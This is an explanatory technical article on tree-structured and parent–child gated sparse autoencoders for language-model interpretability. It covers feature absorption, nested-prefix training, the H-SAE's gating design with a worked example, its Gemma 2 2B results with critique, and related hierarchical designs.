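# Tree-structured and parent–child gated sparse autoencoders

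## What sparse autoencoders do and where a hierarchy can be built in

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one as a short list of learned features. Researchers mostly apply it to language models, whose internal states are long vectors of numbers with no obvious meaning. They hope that each feature will match something a person can name, such as a topic, a grammatical role, or a breed of dog. In the ordinary design, the features form an unordered collection, although human concepts are nested, as a corgi is a kind of dog and a dog is a kind of animal. Tree-structured and parent–child gated sparse autoencoders build these relations into the autoencoder, placing features for narrow concepts beneath features for broad ones.

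### The TopK autoencoder

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and each layer takes that vector as input and adds its output to it. The value of such a vector at a chosen layer is called an activation, written $x$ below. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, it has 768 entries. The model seems to represent far more than 768 concepts. The usual explanation is that each concept has its own direction in the space and these directions overlap slightly, which is why researchers learn so little from looking at single entries.

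The autoencoder is an attempt to recover those directions. The version on which most later designs build comes from Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

Here $z$ is the code, and each of its entries is a latent. To compute a latent's value, the encoder subtracts a learned offset $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$ from the activation and takes the dot product of the result with the latent's encoder vector (a row of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$). TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. Each latent also has a decoder vector (a column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$). The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is the sum of the active latents' decoder vectors, each multiplied by its latent's value, plus the offset. The set of decoder vectors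 is the dictionary, and the number of latents is its width. Training adjusts the encoder vectors, decoder vectors and offset to reduce the reconstruction error $\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2$.

L0 is the average number of latents active on one input. TopK fixes it at $k$. Earlier autoencoders instead penalized the sum of the latent values (an L1 penalty), which controlled L0 only indirectly and also pulled every value towards zero. The number of latents in an autoencoder has grown large. For example, Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4.

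At such widths many latents stop firing. Gao and colleagues call a latent dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens, and they saw up to 90% of latents die without countermeasures. They reduced this to 7% in their largest model by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. A hierarchy creates a similar problem, because a child that can fire only alongside its parent gets no training signal while the parent is inactive.

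Two measures of reconstruction recur in this literature. Variance explained is one minus the squared error divided by the error of always guessing the mean activation. Cross-entropy loss recovered asks how well the language model still predicts the next token when it has to run on $\hat{x}$ instead of $x$. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of eight evaluations for sparse autoencoders, define it as

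$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\mathrm{orig}} - H_0}$$

where $H_{\mathrm{orig}}$ is the model's normal prediction loss, $H^*$ the loss with the reconstruction in place, and $H_0$ the loss with the activation set to zero. A perfect reconstruction scores 1. The scale flatters, though. Zeroing the residual stream wrecks the model, so even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. The 16-million-latent autoencoder scored 98.2%, yet GPT-4 running on its reconstructions predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. Small gaps near the top of this scale can therefore be large in substance.

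Neither number measures whether the latents mean anything. The usual tool for that is automated interpretability scoring. In Karvonen and colleagues' version, a language model describes a latent from texts on which it fires, and a language-model judge uses the description to predict which of 14 new sequences will activate it. Four of the sequences come from texts on which the latent fires, and ten are random. The score is the judge's accuracy. A judge that picked none of the sequences would still be right on about ten of the 14, which leaves limited room for good autoencoders to score higher. Karvonen and colleagues note that this kind of scoring has often failed to distinguish between architectures.

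### Splitting and absorption

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of the concept "dog", with "corgi" and "greyhound" beneath it. Following earlier work on the geometry of concepts in language models, the paper treats the representation of "corgi" as the sum of a direction $d$ for "dog" and a direction $c$ for whatever sets corgis apart from other dogs. The representation of "greyhound" is likewise $d + g$. An ideal dictionary would have three latents, with decoder vectors $d$, $c$ and $g$, and the latents for $d$ and $c$ would fire on a text about a corgi.

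Training for sparsity discourages this dictionary. In feature splitting, the "dog" latent disappears as the dictionary grows, and latents for the separate breeds replace it, with decoder vectors $d + c$, $d + g$ and so on. Each breed then needs one active latent instead of two. The "dog" direction $d$ remains only as a shared component of these vectors, so even if the language model uses the broad concept, no latent represents it.

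Feature absorption is a partial version of the same thing and is harder to notice. The "dog" latent still fires on greyhounds, but the "corgi" latent's decoder vector is now $d + c$, and the "dog" latent no longer fires on corgis. Anyone who inspects the "dog" latent will see it fire on greyhounds, poodles and dogs of no stated breed, and will wrongly conclude that it detects all dogs.

This exchange can lower the training loss. Both dictionaries reconstruct the corgi activation perfectly, but the first uses two active latents, $d$ and $c$, while the second uses one along $d + c$. Under TopK, using one fewer latent frees one of the $k$ places for some other part of the activation, so the total error can fall. Under an L1 penalty, the penalty itself falls. If $d$ and $c$ are perpendicular and all decoder vectors have length one, the penalty is 2 for two separate latents and $\sqrt{2}$, or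 about 1.41, for a single latent along $d + c$.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), who named the phenomenon in *A is for Absorption*, isolated this cause in a toy experiment. They made artificial activations out of four features with perpendicular directions. Feature 0 was present in 25% of inputs and the other three in 5% each. When the features fired independently, an autoencoder with four latents recovered all of them. The researchers then changed one condition, so that feature 1 occurred only together with feature 0, still in 5% of inputs. The latent for feature 0 now stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, and the decoder vector of the latent for feature 1 became the sum of the two feature directions. Together, the two latents averaged 0.25 activations per input, against 0.30 if each had tracked its own feature. Chanin and colleagues also proved that absorption lowers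 the loss in this setting.

Real models show the same pattern. In one autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that fired on tokens starting with S but not on the token "short". A separate latent for "short" fired there, and its decoder vector contained a small component of the starts-with-S direction. Switching that latent off strongly reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter, but it did almost nothing when they first removed the starts-with-S component, so the effect came mostly from the absorbed component. They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones, which suggests that scaling up won't fix it.

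The SAEBench absorption score grew out of this spelling task. Karvonen and colleagues train a linear classifier for each first letter and treat its direction $p$ as the true direction of the concept. They identify the main latents for the letter, then look for tokens on which those latents supply less of $p$ than the activation contains. On such a token, the score is $A/(A+M)$, where $M$ is the amount of $p$ that the main latents contribute and $A$ is the amount that other latents contribute. Tokens without absorption score zero. The benchmark averages the score over all tokens that the classifier gets right and plots one minus the average, so higher is better. The score is a careful measure of absorption in one hierarchy, words and their first letters, and extending it to others, such as dogs and corgis, relies on analogy.

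### The nested-prefix loss

One remedy leaves the architecture alone and changes the loss. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and choose several prefix lengths $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$, the last being the full width. For each length $m$, the first $m$ latents have to reconstruct the input without the rest:

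$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \{m_1,\dots,m_n\}} \big\| x - \big(W^{\mathrm{dec}}_{1:m}\, z_{1:m} + b\big) \big\|_2^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{aux}}$$

The subscript $1{:}m$ keeps only the first $m$ latents and their decoder vectors, and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{aux}}$ is the extra term against dead latents. Suppose "dog" is latent 40, "corgi" is latent 9,000, and the shortest prefix has 1,000 latents. The first term of the sum then leaves out "corgi", so if "dog" is silent on a corgi text, that reconstruction lacks the direction $d$ and its error goes up. Each latent has the same value in every term that includes it, so "dog" cannot fire for the short prefix and stay silent for the long one. A hole in "dog" on corgi texts therefore increases the loss.

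In a toy model with a tree of features, Bussmann and colleagues found that a standard autoencoder's parent latent stopped firing whenever one of its children fired, while a nested-prefix autoencoder's parent latent kept firing. This protection depends on where the prefix boundaries fall. If "dog" and "corgi" lie between the same two prefix lengths, every loss term that includes one also includes the other, so training again rewards keeping "dog" silent when "corgi" fires. Bussmann and colleagues tried both fixed prefix lengths and lengths resampled for each batch. With random lengths, a boundary can sometimes fall between any two latents.

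Nested-prefix training still produces a flat list. A latent's position in the list roughly indicates how general it is, but the list doesn't record that "corgi" belongs under "dog" rather than "cat", and "corgi" can fire when "dog" doesn't. Researchers have to reconstruct the tree after training, usually from activation coverage, the share of a child's firings on which the candidate parent also fires. Muchane and colleagues object to the flat list for these reasons, and also because without a recorded structure, the autoencoder can't skip parts of the dictionary that cannot apply to an input.

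### Gates, routers and links

The alternative is to build the hierarchy into the architecture. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, point out that the field has not agreed on what criteria a meaningful hierarchy must satisfy. It therefore helps to distinguish the properties that each design guarantees for any training data from those that someone has to check after training.

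A gate sets a child latent to zero whenever its parent is inactive. With $z_c$ for the child's ordinary value and $z^*$ for values after gating, the rule is

$$z_c^* = z_c \cdot \mathbf{1}[\,z_p^* > 0\,]$$

where the last factor is 1 if the parent fires and 0 otherwise. This copies an assumption about the concepts themselves, that no text is about a corgi without being about a dog. (*SynthSAEBench* (2026), a generator of artificial test data, builds its hierarchies with the same multiplication.) The H-SAE of Muchane and colleagues gives each parent latent its own small dictionary of children, and *Digging Deeper* (2026) adopts a similar two-level design. The Tree SAE, which Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, introduced, keeps a record of each child's parent and revises it during training.

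A gate makes activation coverage 100% by construction, because a "corgi" latent beneath "dog" cannot fire while "dog" is inactive. This prevents the child from absorbing its parent, since absorption would require "corgi" to fire in place of "dog". An ungated latent elsewhere in the dictionary could still fire on corgis in place of "dog", leaving both "dog" and its "corgi" child inactive. The gate also doesn't guarantee that parent and child are related in meaning, which depends on training. Cao and colleagues stress that a parent that fires on a large share of all tokens will cover almost any child, related or not. A tree also allows only one parent per child. *When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026) reports a latent with three parents, each active on more than 92% of the positions where the child fired, and a tree would have to drop two of them.

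A router works on whole inputs. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) describes the Switch SAE, in which a small network uses the activation to choose one of several expert dictionaries. Only latents in that expert can fire, so latents from different experts never fire together, and the other experts don't have to be computed. What each expert specialises in depends on training. No latent sits above the experts, so if corgi texts go to one and greyhound texts to another, each needs its own copy of "dog". Mudide and colleagues designed the router to save computation, so any hierarchy among concepts would be accidental. Muchane and colleagues observe that the experts don't distinguish high-level from low-level features.

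Explicit links can join latents in separate dictionaries. In *From Atoms to Trees*, Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026) train a series of autoencoders jointly with the parent–child relationships between their latents. They call the result HSAE, but it is called the feature-forest SAE here to distinguish it from the H-SAE. Its links point from "corgi" in one dictionary to "dog" in another, which nested-prefix training does not provide. But a link does not switch any latent off. Whether "dog" fires on a corgi text depends on how closely training has aligned the two latents, so coverage has to be measured, whereas a gate guarantees it.

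## Attaching a small child dictionary to each parent latent

Muchane and colleagues' H-SAE gives each parent latent a small dictionary of child latents. They based the design on a theory of how language models arrange broad and narrow concepts in space. The theory explains some choices that would otherwise look arbitrary, such as restricting each child dictionary to four or eight dimensions.

### The geometry of "dog" and "corgi"

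The theory comes from *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024). It describes the last step of a language model, which turns a final vector $\ell$ into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Each token $y$ has a fixed vector $g(y)$, called its unembedding. A larger dot product $\ell \cdot g(y)$ makes the token more likely. Adding a vector $v$ to $\ell$ changes the log-odds of token $y_1$ against token $y_0$ by exactly $v \cdot (g(y_1) - g(y_0))$, regardless of the input text.

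Park and colleagues set two requirements for a vector $v$ to represent "dog". Adding $v$ must make dog words more likely, and it must not change the odds between one dog word and another. A vector that raised the odds of "corgi" over "greyhound" would represent a mixture of "dog" and "corgi". By the formula above, the second requirement means that $v$ has the same dot product with the unembedding of every dog word. Park and colleagues use this shared value to set the length of the concept's vector. Because concepts then have lengths as well as directions, it makes sense to add and subtract them.

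They prove that if such vectors exist, and if every word for the narrow concept is also a word for the broad one, then

$$\ell_{\mathrm{dog}} \perp \big(\ell_{\mathrm{corgi}} - \ell_{\mathrm{dog}}\big)$$

So the vector for "corgi" is the vector for "dog" ($d$ in the earlier example) plus a perpendicular remainder ($c$). The breed vectors form the corners of a shape that Park and colleagues call a polytope. With 16 breeds, the differences between corners span at most 15 of the space's thousands of dimensions, so a dictionary for dog breeds doesn't need the whole space.

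Park and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2B with 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. They estimated each concept's vector from 70% of its words and found that the remaining words projected onto it about as the theory predicts. They also added the difference between the "animal" and "plant" vectors to the model's final vector. This raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.13 on average, while the log-odds between mammal and reptile words changed by only 0.06. The mammal–reptile change had a standard deviation of 1.22 across word pairs, so the theory holds better for averages than for single words.

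The perpendicular relation was harder to establish, because in a space with thousands of dimensions almost any two random vectors are nearly perpendicular. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that these patterns occur practically everywhere, including where, under the theory, they shouldn't. Kiho Park, the first author, agreed in a reply that the original experiments lacked baselines and pointed to a revised version that has them.

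The first new baseline pairs each child with a random parent, which gives a cosine similarity far from zero. The second shuffles the unembeddings among the words, so that a "concept" becomes an arbitrary list such as dog, sandwich and running. The perpendicular relation survived this shuffling, so part of the original effect came merely from the child's words being a subset of the parent's. Park and colleagues then broke the subset relation by estimating each vector from its own random 70% of the words. The effect vanished for the shuffled unembeddings but remained for the real ones, which is good evidence that meaning contributes to the geometry. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) agrees that the hierarchical geometry is real, but traces it to how often words appear near one another and treats the perpendicular relation as approximate.

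The H-SAE never requires a child to be perpendicular to its parent, so an approximate relation is enough. Park and colleagues first whiten the space, rescaling it until the unembeddings vary equally in every direction. They say that this technique works only for the final layer and that the geometry of internal layers is an open question. This leaves a larger gap between the theory and the H-SAE, because Muchane and colleagues trained their main models on layer 20, an internal layer, without whitening. The theory gives a reason to try the architecture there but doesn't predict that it will work.

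### From activation to reconstruction

Muchane and colleagues define the model's output as

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{K}} \Big( z_j\, d_j + \Pi_j^{\mathrm{up}}\, \mathrm{SAE}_1^{j}\big(\Pi_j^{\mathrm{down}} x\big) \Big)$$

where $\mathcal{K}$ is the set of active parents. The computation has five steps:

1. The top-level encoder computes a value for every parent latent, and TopK keeps the $k$ largest. These parents form $\mathcal{K}$.
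2. For each active parent $j$, a learned matrix $\Pi_j^{\mathrm{down}}$ turns the activation $x$ into a short vector of $s$ numbers.
3. A small encoder belonging to that parent computes a value for each of its children from the short vector, and keeps only the largest.
4. The winning child's value multiplies its decoder vector, which also has $s$ entries, and a second learned matrix $\Pi_j^{\mathrm{up}}$ maps the result back to full size.
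5. The model adds the parents' contributions $z_j d_j$ and the children's contributions to give $\hat{x}$.

Because the inactive parents' dictionaries never run, the top level accounts for most of the computation.

The child encoder reads the activation itself, not what the parent has left unexplained. A child of "dog" can therefore add more of the "dog" direction to correct its parent's strength, as well as supply the detail of the breed. Its decoder vector may then mix the correction with the detail.

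The subspace also has fewer dimensions than the theory suggests it needs. Muchane and colleagues use $s = 4$ dimensions for 16 children and $s = 8$ for 64. Park and colleagues prove that the polytope of a natural category is a simplex, the shape whose corners are as independent as possible, such as a triangle or a tetrahedron. Sixteen independent corners need 15 dimensions, so 16 children in four dimensions must overlap. This overlap is tolerable because the rule of one child per parent means the decoder never has to represent two siblings at once.

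Allowing only one active child per parent suits values that exclude each other, such as "corgi" and "greyhound" for a single dog. It works less well for a text that compares the two breeds, or for a parent with children of different kinds. If "corgi" and "puppy" are both children of "dog", only one can be active for a text about a corgi puppy, and another parent has to represent the rest.

The paper's equation and pseudocode disagree on how many children of each active parent can fire. The equation keeps only one, because a narrower concept is meant to sit at one corner of the polytope. Algorithm 1, the pseudocode, omits this selection, so every child of an active parent contributes. With 32 active parents, up to 512 children could then fire in the smaller version and up to 2,048 in the larger. Each child dictionary would be close to an ordinary linear map, which could improve reconstruction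 without learning any concepts. The published examples show one child beneath each parent, as in the equation, so the omission is probably an oversight.

### A worked example

In a small example, activations have four entries. The first measures "dog", and the second separates corgis (positive) from greyhounds (negative). The third measures "royalty", and the fourth separates queens (positive) from kings (negative). The model has two parents, "dog" and "royalty", whose encoder and decoder vectors lie along the first and third axes. Each parent has a one-dimensional child subspace, so $s = 1$. The subspace for "dog" is the second axis, with the children "corgi" and "greyhound", and the subspace for "royalty" is the fourth, with "queen" and "king". The top level keeps one parent, so $k = 1$.

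A text about a corgi gives $x = (0.8,\ 0.5,\ 0.3,\ 0.1)$. The parents' values are 0.8 for "dog" and 0.3 for "royalty", so TopK keeps "dog". Projecting down to its subspace gives 0.5. The child values are 0.5 for "corgi" and $-0.5$ for "greyhound", so "corgi" wins, and projecting back up gives $(0,\ 0.5,\ 0,\ 0)$. The sum is

$$\hat{x} = (0.8,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0) + (0,\ 0.5,\ 0,\ 0) = (0.8,\ 0.5,\ 0,\ 0)$$

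and the squared error is $0.3^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.10$. With the parent alone it would be 0.35.

A passage about a queen and her corgis might give $x = (0.4,\ 0.7,\ 0.5,\ 0.2)$, where the strongest signal is "corgi" at 0.7. But TopK compares only the parents, and "royalty" at 0.5 is larger than "dog" at 0.4, so the "corgi" latent never runs. The model returns $(0,\ 0,\ 0.5,\ 0.2)$, with an error of $0.4^2 + 0.7^2 = 0.65$. Keeping "dog" instead would have given an error of $0.5^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.29$. TopK selects the worse parent because it ignores what the children could contribute.

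A flat TopK autoencoder with the same six latents and two active places would keep "corgi" at 0.7 and "royalty" at 0.5, with an error of only 0.20, but it would leave "dog" inactive on a text about corgis. The H-SAE's gate prevents "corgi" from being active without its parent, "dog", but loses some accuracy on such inputs.

Training can reduce these losses by adding some of the child directions to the parent's encoder vector, so that strong evidence of a breed also raises "dog". In this example that works badly, because a component that raises "dog" on corgis lowers it on greyhounds.

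The same passage shows that the gate is binary. If "royalty" falls from 0.5 to 0.39, "dog" is selected instead with its unchanged value of 0.4, and "corgi" jumps from zero to its full 0.7. The parent's value multiplies only the parent's decoder vector, so a weak parent can have a strong child. A tiny change in the input near the cutoff can also switch a large contribution on or off.

### The loss and its weights

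With the weights that Muchane and colleagues use for their main models, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + 0.1\,\|x - \hat{x}^{\mathrm{high}}\|_2^2 + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ortho}} + 0.001\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{sparse}}$$

The second term measures how well the parents reconstruct the activation without any children. In the first corgi example, the parents' error of 0.35 adds 0.035 to the loss. Muchane and colleagues include this term so that the parents carry meaning themselves rather than only determining which child dictionaries run.

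If the parents are listed first and the children after them, the first two terms of the H-SAE loss are the Matryoshka objective with two nested prefixes, except that the shorter prefix has a weight of 0.1. The H-SAE therefore combines a gate with a weak form of the training that the gate is meant to replace. If it shows less absorption than a TopK model, either the gate or that training could be responsible.

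The third term, the bi-orthogonality penalty, compares each parent's encoder vector with every other parent's decoder vector:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ortho}} = \frac{\|ED - \mathrm{diag}(ED)\|_F}{m^2 - m}$$

Here $m$ is the number of parents, $E$ and $D$ are the top-level encoder and decoder matrices, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Entry $(i, j)$ of $ED$ measures how strongly parent $j$'s contribution to the output would excite parent $i$ if the output were fed back into the encoder. Muchane and colleagues hoped that pushing these entries towards zero would prevent duplicates, such as several latents for "dog", but they are unsure that it does. They did observe that the penalty prevents dead latents, with well under 1% of latents staying inactive over a million tokens. The extra loss of Gao and colleagues did the same in the baseline models.

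The penalty as printed would be only about $1/m$ even if every off-diagonal entry of $ED$ were 1. With 16,000 parents, that is 0.00006, before the weight of 0.1 reduces it further. A penalty this small should hardly affect training, so the released code may scale it differently. Algorithm 1 also multiplies the matrices in the opposite order, which would compare entries of the activation instead of latents. Anyone who wants to reproduce the reported effect on dead latents should check the scaling and the multiplication order against the code.

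The last term is an L1 penalty on the values of parents and children. In the main text, it acts on latents outside the top $k$, but in Algorithm 1 it acts on those TopK keeps. Muchane and colleagues say they want the model to use only its most informative latents and to have some freedom to use fewer than the fixed $k$, which makes more sense if the penalty applies to the active latents.

### What the ablations show

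Muchane and colleagues tested the two extra penalties on a smaller problem. They took the unembeddings of Gemma 2 2B, discarded those of rare and meaningless tokens, and whitened the remaining 186,032. On these they trained four versions of the H-SAE, each with 2,048 parents, 32 children per parent and $k = 5$. One version had both penalties, two had only one, and the fourth had neither. They then looked at which latents fired on chosen words such as "Queen", "Chicago" and "London".

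The researchers saw no obvious advantage from either penalty. In all four versions, for example, the strongest parent for "Queen" was a latent for words meaning "king". The comparison is qualitative and has no scores, and they chose the printed examples to show a variety of latents. It supports treating both penalties as optional for interpretability, but it can't exclude a moderate effect. None of the ablations removes the gate or the parents' own reconstruction term, which are more important parts of the design, so they don't show which of the two reduces absorption.

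Whitening made a much larger difference. Without it, the researchers could see no coherent meaning in the latents. They conclude that a reconstruction error other than plain Euclidean distance could greatly improve interpretability. Yet they use plain Euclidean distance on layer 20, where they only scale each activation to length one. The architecture may therefore be capable of more than the main experiments show, although nobody has a whitening method with a theoretical basis for internal layers.

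### Results on Gemma 2 2B

For the main experiments, Muchane and colleagues collected one billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B on Wikipedia text. About half came from English articles and the rest from 128 other language editions. They trained H-SAEs with $k = 32$ and either 16 or 64 children per parent, and trained TopK autoencoders on the same data as baselines. The baselines reconstructed activations about as well as Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of autoencoders.

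The H-SAE improved reconstruction at every dictionary size tested, in both variance explained and cross-entropy loss. According to the paper, an H-SAE with 64 children per parent matched a standard autoencoder with "32 top-level features", presumably 32,000, using a quarter of the compute. Since the top level uses most of the compute, this suggests about 8,000 parents and so roughly half a million children, which is many more latents to interpret than the standard autoencoder has.

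On the first-letter absorption test, the H-SAE showed less absorption than the TopK baseline, and its absorption grew more slowly with width. This fits the argument for the design, which is that a top-level latent for "corgi" is less useful when a child latent under "dog" can represent it.

Muchane and colleagues also tested for duplicate latents across languages. Standard autoencoders often learn one latent for a French full stop and another for an English one, even though the language model shares features between languages. The researchers took 1,000 English passages of 16 to 48 tokens and translated them into French, Spanish and German with Gemini 2.0 Flash. They recorded the eight strongest latents on the last token of each version, then counted the latents that appeared in only one of the two sets being compared. This count runs from 0 for identical sets to 16 for sets with nothing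 in common. The number of shared latents is eight minus half the count.

| Language pair | Difference, H-SAE | Difference, TopK | Shared of 8, H-SAE | Shared of 8, TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–French | 8.448 | 9.772 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| English–Spanish | 8.190 | 9.598 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| English–German | 9.372 | 10.938 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| French–Spanish | 5.748 | 7.170 | 5.1 | 4.4 |
| French–German | 7.306 | 9.038 | 4.3 | 3.5 |
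| Spanish–German | 7.476 | 9.270 | 4.3 | 3.4 |

The H-SAE shares between 0.7 and 0.9 more latents out of eight in every language pair. The gain is modest, and more than half of the strongest latents still differ between English and each of the other languages. Some of that difference comes from the translations rather than the autoencoder, since a German translation may end on a different word from the English original. The test also measures duplication, not hierarchy, so a flat dictionary with broader latents could do equally well.

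The evidence for the hierarchy itself consists of examples. One parent fires on marriage, including the Hindi word "shaadi" and the Serbian "svadba", and has children for divorce, engagement and marriage. Another fires on airports and has children for American airports, the word "airport" and the size of an airport. A "Bay Area" parent has a child for Stanford. These groups are easy to understand, but they mix several relations. An American airport is a kind of airport, whereas Stanford is a place in the Bay Area and a divorce is the end of a marriage. In Park and colleagues' theory, a narrower concept is one whose words all belong to the broader concept. The gate's requirement is weaker, since a child only has to be useful on some of the inputs where its parent fires.

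### How far the comparison can be trusted

Both models have $k = 32$, but the H-SAE also activates one child for each of its 32 active parents. Up to 64 latents therefore contribute to its reconstruction, compared with 32 in the TopK baseline. Some of the H-SAE's advantage in reconstruction and absorption may come from being less sparse. A flat autoencoder would also reconstruct better with 64 active latents than with 32, and Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in sparser autoencoders.

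Muchane and colleagues partly anticipate this objection, arguing that the extra capacity is highly constrained because a child can fire only with its parent. A rough count supports them. Picking one child from 16 takes 4 bits of information, compared with 14 bits for picking one latent from about 16,000, so the H-SAE's 32 children add much less freedom than 32 more latents from a flat dictionary would. But each child also has its own value, and explaining an activation can still require reading up to 64 latents. Many of the children may be negligible, since their values on the unembeddings were usually close to zero. A fair test would compare the H-SAE with flat autoencoders at $k = 32$ and $k = 64$, and report the average number of children whose values are large enough to matter.

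The choice of baseline matters as much as the sparsity. A TopK autoencoder does nothing to prevent absorption, so outperforming it shows that the H-SAE is useful but not that the gate is needed. A better baseline would be a Matryoshka autoencoder with one prefix boundary and the same numbers of total and active latents as the H-SAE. Its training objective would also encourage parents to keep firing, as the H-SAE's does, so any remaining difference would come from the gate and the small subspaces.

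An independent group, Grandien and colleagues, later compared the H-SAE with a TopK autoencoder, two Matryoshka variants and two other designs. They used embeddings from the image models CLIP and DINOv2 and activations from Gemma-4 E2B, a newer Google model. Most of the hierarchies they found on CLIP had only two levels. They note that the H-SAE's hierarchy always contains all 6,137 of its latents. Each of its child latents has a parent from the first training step, whether or not the two turn out to be related. For the other designs, they had to infer the links after training, and a latent without a convincing parent could stay outside the graph.

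### Full-width child encoders and several active children

*Digging Deeper* describes a variant, the HiSAE, that relaxes two of the H-SAE's restrictions. Each child encoder reads the whole input instead of a projection into a small subspace, and each active parent keeps its 16 strongest children instead of one. The model has 4,096 parents with 512 children each, for a total of about 2.1 million latents. With 32 active parents, up to 544 latents can fire on one input. The gate is the same as in the H-SAE. The loss is plain reconstruction error, with no term that trains the parents to reconstruct the input without their children.

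The researchers start with an image classifier called a concept embedding model, which first predicts human-named concepts, such as "contains fruit", and then uses them to classify the image. The model computes a short vector for each concept, and the researchers use the HiSAE to find finer concepts in these vectors. Under "fruit", a parent latent might represent apples and one of its children red apples. The researchers then turn the latents into labels for training a new classifier, so people only need to label the broad concepts.

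These concept vectors have only 16 entries each. Sixteen independent decoder vectors are enough to reconstruct any such vector exactly, and the HiSAE can use 544, so the limit on active latents does little to force the model towards meaningful features. Giving the children a smaller subspace would also gain little with so few entries. The HiSAE shows that the gate works with several children per parent, but it is little help in deciding how many to allow for language model activations.

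The researchers checked the discovered concepts against a bank of concepts withheld from the first classifier. They measured each match by ROC-AUC, the chance that a random image with the concept scores higher than a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Only one dataset, PseudoKitchens-2, has labels for both discovered levels. Its 10,000 training images show computer-generated kitchens, in which apples and potatoes come in five variants each and peppers in three. The new classifier averaged 0.80 for ingredients and 0.79 for their variants, and most of the variants in the bank had a match in every run.

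Those averages somewhat overstate how well the method works. The researchers matched each withheld concept to the discovered concept that fitted it best, and counted the match only if it scored above 0.7. They left everything else out of the average, including any discovered concept that corresponded to nothing in the bank. The lower-level result is also based on only 13 variants of three ingredients.

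On the other four datasets, where only the upper level has labels, the HiSAE did about as well as a flat autoencoder. For example, it scored 0.94 against 0.93 on sums of handwritten digits and 0.85 against 0.88 on animal photographs. Classification accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the version with the flat autoencoder. Correcting the discovered concepts by hand often improved the classifier's final answer, but some corrections made it worse, especially on PseudoKitchens-2. The researchers suspect this was due to errors or biases in the labels they derived from the latents.

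## Learning which latent is whose parent during training

The H-SAE and the HiSAE fix the tree before training starts, giving every parent the same number of children. Training then determines only what each latent means. This is wasteful, since a parent for "dog" could use a hundred children while a parent for the full stop may need none, and the children of a rarely active parent get little training. The Tree SAE of Cao and colleagues uses the same kind of gate but reassigns children to parents during training.

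### Sparse coding on a given tree

Tree-structured dictionaries are older than sparse autoencoders. Jenatton, Mairal and colleagues (2010), in *Proximal Methods for Hierarchical Sparse Coding*, learned them for images and text. Sparse coding has no encoder. Instead, an optimizer searches for the best code $z$ for each input separately. Jenatton and colleagues wanted codes in which a latent can be nonzero only if all its ancestors in the tree are nonzero, so that "corgi" can contribute only if "dog" and "animal" do. They minimize

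$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|x - Dz\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{g} \omega_g \|z_g\|$$

where $D$ is the dictionary, $\lambda$ and $\omega_g$ are weights, and there is one group $g$ for each latent, consisting of that latent and all its descendants. The penalty tends to set whole groups to zero, and setting the "dog" group to zero also switches off "corgi".

Suppose "dog" has one child, "corgi", their decoder vectors are perpendicular with length one, and all weights are 1. An input contains 0.6 of "dog" and 1.3 of "corgi". An ordinary L1 penalty would subtract 1 from each value, stopping at zero, which leaves "corgi" at 0.3 without its parent. The tree penalty (with Euclidean norms) also reduces "corgi" to 0.3, but then shrinks the pair $(0.6, 0.3)$ together. The pair's length is 0.67, less than 1, so both become zero. If the input contains 2.0 of "corgi" instead, the pair after the first step is $(0.6, 1.0)$,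 with a length of 1.17, and both latents stay active, at about 0.09 and 0.14. The larger "corgi" value has kept "dog" active. A gate acts only from parent to child, so a strong "corgi" value does not switch on "dog".

Unlike gates, the penalty can leave a child active when its parent is zero. This can happen when values must not be negative, as in Jenatton and colleagues' text experiments and in most sparse autoencoders, because that constraint can set the parent to zero without doing the same to the child.

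The tree helped most when many pixels were missing. On small image patches with 90% of the pixels missing, the mean squared error (multiplied by 100) was 65.9 with a tree and 72.1 with a flat dictionary of the same size. With half the pixels missing, the figures were 18.6 and 19.3. In a tree of 13 topics learned from 1,714 papers from the machine-learning conference NIPS, common function words appeared at the root and subfields such as neuroscience and optimization appeared beneath it, though nobody had assigned these meanings to the nodes. Jenatton and colleagues expected the dictionary elements to organize themselves to fit whatever tree was imposed, because the dictionary is learned.

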